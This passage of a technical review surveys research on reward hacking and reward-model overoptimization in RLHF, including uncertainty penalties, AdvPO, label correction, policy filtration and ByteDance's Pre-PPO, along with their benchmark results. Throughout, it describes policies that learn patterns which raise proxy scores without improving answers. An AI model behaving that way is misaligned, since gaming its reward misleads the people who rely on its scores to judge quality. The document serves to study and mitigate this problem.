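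Contrastive rewards were not among the methods tested. The collapse under standardized scores suggests that shifting and scaling the reward isn't enough when nothing limits its size. But the experiment does support using a reference response. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score with no reference did much worse than using one reference per prompt, which worked about as well as using ten. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in GRPO even without PAR, and they suspect that the critic contributes to reward hacking in PPO.

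### Penalizing uncertain scores

A correction can change the ranking of responses only if it uses information about each response. In a reward-model ensemble, that information is how much the models disagree. Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models with different random seeds and used the variance of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. A common version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but its variance is about 2.2, while the first answer's is close to zero. Subtracting half the variance lowers the second answer's score to about 1.4 and leaves the first's at about 2.0, so the first answer now ranks higher.

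Ensembles need a lot of computing resources because every model has to be available during training. They also miss errors that all the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), with the Fudan Shen very probably among them, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The model turns a prompt and response into a vector e, its last-layer embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The uncertainty is

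U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant unrelated to the λ above, and b scales the uncertainty. U is higher the less a response resembles the training data. For example, if embeddings are two-dimensional and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a response whose embedding is a unit vector in the first direction has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one whose embedding is a unit vector in the second direction has an uncertainty of b.

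The proof that U bounds the error assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an additional constant, which the method drops. Another weakness is that M counts each response separately, while human comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. If both responses in every pair share some feature, M treats that feature as well covered, even though its value can't be inferred from the comparisons.

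### Optimizing against the worst case

Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) uses this uncertainty to train against a pessimistic reward model. It considers all last-layer weights within a distance b of the learned ones, with distance measured using M, and finds the weights that make the policy look worst relative to a set of reference responses. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, and let φ be the learned weights. The worst case is then

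φᵀg − b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

The policy maximizes this quantity minus the usual KL penalty. The uncertainty applies to the policy's average behaviour, so AdvPO is less cautious than a method that penalizes each response separately. Suppose half the responses have a rare feature and the other half have its exact opposite. An error in that feature's weight would raise half the scores and lower the other half by the same amount, so the average would not change. A method that penalizes each response separately would still lower every score.

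References have a different role here than in contrastive rewards. Zhang and colleagues note in a proof that once the weights are fixed, subtracting the reference score doesn't change which policy is best. The references matter because they affect which weights are the worst case.

To test AdvPO, they followed Gao and colleagues' design with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies. They also mislabelled 30% of the comparisons at random and turned off the KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimization. Under PPO, the proxy reward kept rising on both HH and Reddit summaries while the gold reward rose and then fell. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed at a small KL distance. Its uncertainty estimate also grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did not do so consistently on summaries, even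 when the ensemble was enlarged to five.

This is the most direct evidence on overoptimization in the papers by the Wei Shen at Fudan. Its main weakness is that it compares AdvPO with PPO run without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, and some of AdvPO's advantage may come simply from keeping the policy close to its starting point.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 summaries, with GPT-4 and human annotators as judges.

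| Opponent | AdvPO's net wins, HH | AdvPO's net wins, summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | 11.0 | 57.0 |
| PPO with the reference score subtracted | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| AdvPO without references | 6.0 | 57.0 |
| Last-layer uncertainty, penalizing each response | 11.5 | 37.0 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 12.5 | 57.0 |
| Ensemble of lightweight adapters (LoRA) | 46.5 | 68.0 |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's gain seems to come from the references. AdvPO beat its reference-free version by as much as it beat plain PPO, and its lead over PPO was far smaller when PPO also subtracted a reference score. That modified PPO is essentially contrastive rewards with a supplied reference in place of the SFT samples. In theory, subtracting a reference score shouldn't change the best policy, so the apparent benefit here probably comes from steadier training or from the rescaling, which AdvPO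 also uses.

### How reliable are the uncertainty estimates?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a last-layer measure of the same form as AdvPO's. Its version of the last-layer measure builds the matrix from differences between paired responses, which avoids the problem with M. This measure had the best combination of accuracy and confidence in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered a great deal. Last-layer methods worked well when it was already trained to predict rewards, but when it was a general language model, they did worse than methods that adapt the whole network. AdvPO takes its embeddings from a trained reward model, the favourable case. *RewardUQ* doesn't test any of the estimates in reinforcement learning.

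None of these estimates would reliably detect length bias. Long answers are common in preference data, so their embeddings resemble those seen in training and their uncertainty is low, even if the reward model has learned to overvalue them. The models in an ensemble trained on the same data can all learn the same bias.

The Wei Shen from Fudan continued this work at Baichuan. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), including Shen, built a reward model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The standard deviation is meant to capture disagreement between people. To capture the model's own uncertainty, they trained three such models and measured how much their scores differed.

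When Lou and colleagues ran PPO without using the uncertainty, the policy beat the SFT model 60.2% of the time according to GPT-4. Penalizing responses above an uncertainty threshold raised the win rate at all three thresholds they tried. The loosest threshold worked best, and they suggest that stricter ones left too few usable responses. The PPO runs apparently measured uncertainty by the single model's predicted spread. If so, the penalty may also steer the policy away from answers that people legitimately disagree about.

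### Correcting the labels

Researchers can also reduce noise before the reward model learns it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), including Shen, trained ten reward models on the HH data in different random orders. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average, even after training on the human label.

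GPT-4 mostly agreed with the models. In the validation data, it matched the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with averages near zero, it matched 54.4%, close to chance. Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth of the data did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping those labels made the data useful.

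Wang and colleagues then trained full reward models with the suspect labels either flipped or made less certain. When they ran PPO without a KL penalty, the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model moved away from the SFT model rapidly and erratically late in training, while the KL distance grew steadily with the corrected models. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the corrected models clearly better on harmful prompts and only slightly better on helpful ones. Binghai Wang and colleagues, including Shen, extended the approach at EMNLP 2024 by automatically adjusting reward-model training to the quality of each pair. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports a similar pattern on the HH data, where reward models learned more from clear preferences than from noisy or ambiguous ones.

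The voting method works best when labelling errors are random, because ten models are then unlikely to learn the same ones. When errors are systematic, all ten may learn the same bias, such as favouring long answers. Their votes may then go against an annotator who correctly preferred a short answer, and flipping that label would make the bias worse. Agreement with GPT-4 is only a partial check, since GPT-4 may share the bias.

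## Unreliable score ranges: filtering responses and choosing prompts

Uncertainty estimates need information beyond the score, such as other reward models or a record of the training data. *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation* (Zhang and Shen, 2024) instead uses the score itself to judge reliability. This was the first version of the policy filtration paper, and Chuheng Zhang and the second Shen contributed equally to it. They found that high and low scores tracked correctness better than middling ones, so their method, PF-PPO, trains the policy mostly on the responses with the highest and lowest scores.

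### How policy filtration works

Zhang and Shen sampled ten answers to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. They grouped answers with similar reward model scores, calculated the share of correct answers in each group, and repeated the process ten times. The share was nearly the same across the ten runs for scores above 0.8, but varied more for mid-range scores. Separately trained reward models showed the same pattern on two other coding benchmarks and two sets of math problems.

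Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would produce some of this pattern. Answers are either right or wrong, so the share of correct answers in a group of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. In a group of 50, that is about 7 percentage points if half the answers are correct and 3 points if 95% are. A middling score may accurately indicate that an answer could be right or wrong.

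For each prompt, PF-PPO samples N responses, ranks them by score and draws training examples with a fixed probability for each rank. Zhang and Shen tried three sets of weights, listed here from the highest-scoring response to the lowest:

best-of-N: (1, 0, …, 0)

best-random: (1/2, 1/(2(N − 1)), …, 1/(2(N − 1)))

best-worst: (1/2, 0, …, 0, 1/2)

With N = 5, best-random gives the top response half the weight and each of the others an eighth. The experiments kept about two of every five responses, which cut the computation for updating the policy and critic by 60%. The updates are ordinary PPO. They treat the selected responses as if they came from the unfiltered policy, because the filtered policy's probabilities are hard to calculate.

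Some high-scoring answers are still wrong. In one example, a program for converting fractions to decimals combined parts of two correct solutions and put a bracket in the wrong place. It would write one third as "0(.3)" instead of "0.(3)". The reward model gave it a high score and gave a low score to a correct program that was harder to read.

### Small gains on coding benchmarks

Zhang and Shen fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and measured how many problems it solved with one answer per problem. They built the LeetCode benchmark themselves from 160 programming-contest problems.

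| Method | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT model | 74.2% | 15.2% |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1% | 25.2% |
| PPO, five responses per prompt | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4% | 30.4% |

Compared with PPO on all five responses, best-random solved about four more problems on HumanEval and five more on LeetCode. Best-worst solved about four more on HumanEval and one more on LeetCode. Gains this small could be due to chance, especially because the researchers took each method's best score on each benchmark from five training epochs. Another table in the paper lists PPO on all five responses at 80.8% on HumanEval, which would reduce best-random's lead there to three or four problems.

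The abstract of the ICML 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues lists larger gains, of 7.9% on HumanEval and 10.0% on LeetCode. These match the relative improvements over Magicoder, an earlier coding model that scored 76.8% on HumanEval, and BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling and scored 30.0% on LeetCode.

Best-of-N filtering failed much more clearly. The model trained with it solved about 21 fewer LeetCode problems than the one trained with PPO on all five responses, and barely beat the SFT model. Zhang and Shen conclude that reinforcement learning needs bad examples as well as good ones. So even if the reward model is reliable at high scores, that isn't enough to make training on high-scoring responses alone work.

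The ICML version also reports gains on two math benchmarks, Ape210K and CMATH, with different kinds of reward. An exact answer checker worked less well as the reward than the learned reward model, although the checker makes fewer mistakes. One possible reason is that a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so it can't distinguish responses when all are right or all are wrong. This could matter because, according to the theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), training is slow when rewards vary little across a policy's responses, however accurate the rewards are. Zhang and colleagues also report that filtering helped with knowledge and instruction following in a further test, labelled Doubao-25k.

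### Does R² measure reliability?

Zhang and Shen use R² to choose a filter before training. R² is the share of the variation in correctness that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. They calculate it from group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers. For responses from the SFT model, R² was 0.886 without filtering, 0.454 with best-of-N, 0.922 with best-random and 0.952 with best-worst.

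A calculation that isn't in their paper shows why a higher R² need not mean more reliable scores. Suppose correctness equals the score plus noise, and the noise has a variance of 0.25 at every score. If V is the variance of the scores, then

R² = V / (V + 0.25)

R² is 0.44 when V is 0.2, 0.80 when V is 1, and 0.94 when V is 4. Discarding middling responses increases V and therefore R², even though the scores in this example are equally reliable across their whole range. Keeping only the top response to each prompt tends to reduce V, which may explain much of the low R² for best-of-N.

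Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, arrived at almost the same filter without assuming that the rewards are noisy. They proved that the subset of responses with the greatest variance in reward always consists of some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring responses. If the subset has two responses, they are the best and the worst. On grade-school math problems, with rewards set by fixed rules for correctness and formatting, choosing responses this way worked better than choosing them at random, at evenly spaced scores, or only from the top. Keeping the extremes can therefore help even without a learned reward model whose errors need filtering out.

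R² also predicts the results less well than it first seems to. Across the 11 methods that Zhang and Shen compare on HumanEval, its correlation with the share of problems solved is about 0.80, but this falls to about 0.47 without best-of-N. The same comparison gives best-random an R² of 0.841, not 0.922, which would rank it below unfiltered training even though it solved the most problems. Zhang and Shen acknowledge that R² is an imperfect guide.

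Their training curves are better evidence that filtering reduces reward hacking. PF-PPO reached about the same proxy reward as PPO with five responses but solved more problems. Faster optimization of the same reward wouldn't by itself explain that difference. But they don't compare the policies at equal KL distances, so the curves can't show whether filtering delays overoptimization.

### Five million prompts and no improvement

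At ByteDance Seed, Shen and colleagues added 5 million new training prompts to an original set of 1 million, but overall test scores did not improve. The scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined, while the policy's responses became less varied.

The team used two main kinds of reward. Task verifiers check an answer directly, for example by running code. A generative reward model compares the policy's response with a reference and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it is whichever of several sampled SFT responses a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model scored highest.

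About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5. These scores alone don't prove reward hacking, because a successful policy should often beat its references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores, though the paper doesn't give a count.

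Their remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original set. Scores are not directly comparable across task domains, so the researchers first normalize them within each domain. They also change the order of training, starting with code, gradually adding math and then moving to the full mixture.

| Model and test set | Original prompts, ordinary order | Pre-PPO, code and math first |
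|---|---:|---:|
| About 25 billion parameters, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| About 150 billion parameters, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| About 25 billion parameters, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| About 150 billion parameters, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |

Human ratings of the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01). Of the five categories that people rated, only the science and math category showed a statistically significant gain on its own. On the harder test set, Pre-PPO without the new training order raised the larger model's score from 34.0 to 35.1, so prompt selection accounted for most of the improvement.

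Results worsened when the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. This fits their view that good prompts are scarce, but they don't report a comparison with a random 10%. Without one, it's hard to separate the benefit of choosing low-scoring prompts from the benefit of adding fewer prompts. Low scores also don't seem to be the best criterion for every task, since restoring some of the math and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded slightly improved the results.

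The kind of reward seemed to affect how long training remained useful. Scores on tasks with verifiers rose throughout. Scores on tasks that used a generative reward model with correct answers rose until about step 2,800. Scores on tasks without correct answers rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. But each kind of reward covered different tasks, so the difference may come partly from the tasks, since creative writing, for example, can't be checked by running it as code can.

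The generative reward model that wasn't given correct answers also mainly distinguished between responses whose wording differed a lot. Verifiers and reward models given correct answers scored even similar responses differently. Shen and colleagues suspect that learning coarse differences first makes it harder for the policy to learn finer ones later, which is another reason they start training with code and math.

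### Are high scores reliable or hacked?

The second Shen co-wrote one paper that relies on high scores and led another that found the worst hacking among them. The papers conflict only in part, because their methods select different things. PF-PPO compares responses to the same prompt and learns from the best, while Pre-PPO compares prompts and removes those where the policy already scores highly. A developer could use both by choosing low-scoring prompts and then training on the best and worst response to each.

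That doesn't show whether a high score is a good sign, because Zhang and Shen's evidence for reliability comes from grouping scores across prompts. Their rank-based filter doesn't guarantee a score in the reliable range, since the best of five poor answers may have a middling score. When they filtered by fixed score thresholds instead, the best-and-worst version solved 81.7% of HumanEval problems, slightly below the rank-based version's 82.4%.

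The type of reward model may matter too. Zhang and Shen's model scores a program without comparing it to a reference, and a high score often means that the program resembles a standard correct solution. In the ByteDance system, a very high score means that a response is much better than its reference. This should be rare if the reference is already correct or the best of several samples, so a very high score is more suspicious there. But the conventional Bradley-Terry model at ByteDance also stopped helping at around step 2,100, so the comparison with a reference can't be the whole explanation.

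The amount of optimization is probably more important. Zhang and Shen first measured reliability on responses from a policy that had not yet trained against the reward model. They repeated the R² test during and after PPO and found little change, but their main coding run made only five passes over 3,000 prompts. ByteDance trained on millions of prompts for thousands of steps and saw test scores rise and then fall. That rise and fall resembles the gold-reward curve that Gao and colleagues measured, and the two papers may describe different parts of that curve. Neither reports the KL distances needed to check this directly.

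Reward hacking also produces high scores in best-of-N sampling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning that scored at the 99.8th percentile, even though its result was wrong and it ignored the required format. Taking the best of only five samples, as PF-PPO does, makes such extreme cases less likely at each step, but repeated training can still move the policy towards them.

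Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors at the top of the range do the most damage. They assume that true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the proxy changes the ranking of responses but not the overall distribution of scores. Let g(u) be the true quality of a response with proxy reward u. With η as the KL coefficient, the best policy for the proxy has an expected gold reward of

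∫ g(u) exp(u/η) du / ∫ exp(u/η) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. At η = 0.1, a response with a proxy reward of 1 has about 150 times the weight of one with a proxy reward of 0.5. Now suppose the proxy reverses the order of the top tenth of responses and ranks all the others correctly. As the KL penalty weakens, the gold reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.925, then falls towards 0.90, the true quality of the response that the proxy ranks highest. The errors are there from the start, but they hardly matter until the policy concentrates on the top responses.

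This model leaves out errors that affect only some responses of a given quality, such as length bias. It still suggests that reliability matters more at the top of the score range than in the middle, so it is risky to assume that high scores will stay trustworthy in a longer training run. The same researchers improved the top of the range by using grading criteria that distinguish between excellent answers. On medical questions, the policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial criteria to 34.4% with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and judged the answers, so some of the gain may reflect its biases.

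### Larger models and better rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models or better rewards would eliminate reward hacking. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged whether each response was a case of reward hacking.

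The hacking rate fell from 42.6% for the smallest model to 18.3% for the largest when the reward checked only the form of the output and favoured refusals. A reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer lowered these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. With the largest model and this better reward, the average response improved, but 26.4% of responses were still worse than the SFT model's.

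Gao and colleagues found no such benefit from a larger policy, but they measured the gap between proxy and gold reward, whereas Yao and colleagues counted individual hacked responses. All the models in Yao and colleagues' study, including the judge, belong to the Qwen3-VL family, so the judge may share some of the other models' errors.

In several of these experiments, hacking was more common among responses whose proxy reward had risen above the SFT model's than among responses overall. This fits ByteDance's experience with high scores better than it fits Zhang and Shen's. Checking more of the response didn't always reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning visual evidence and used keyword matching to detect the mentions, hacking increased at every model size. On a separate chart task, where a vision-language model checked the evidence, the hacking rate fell from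 10.0% to 8.5%.
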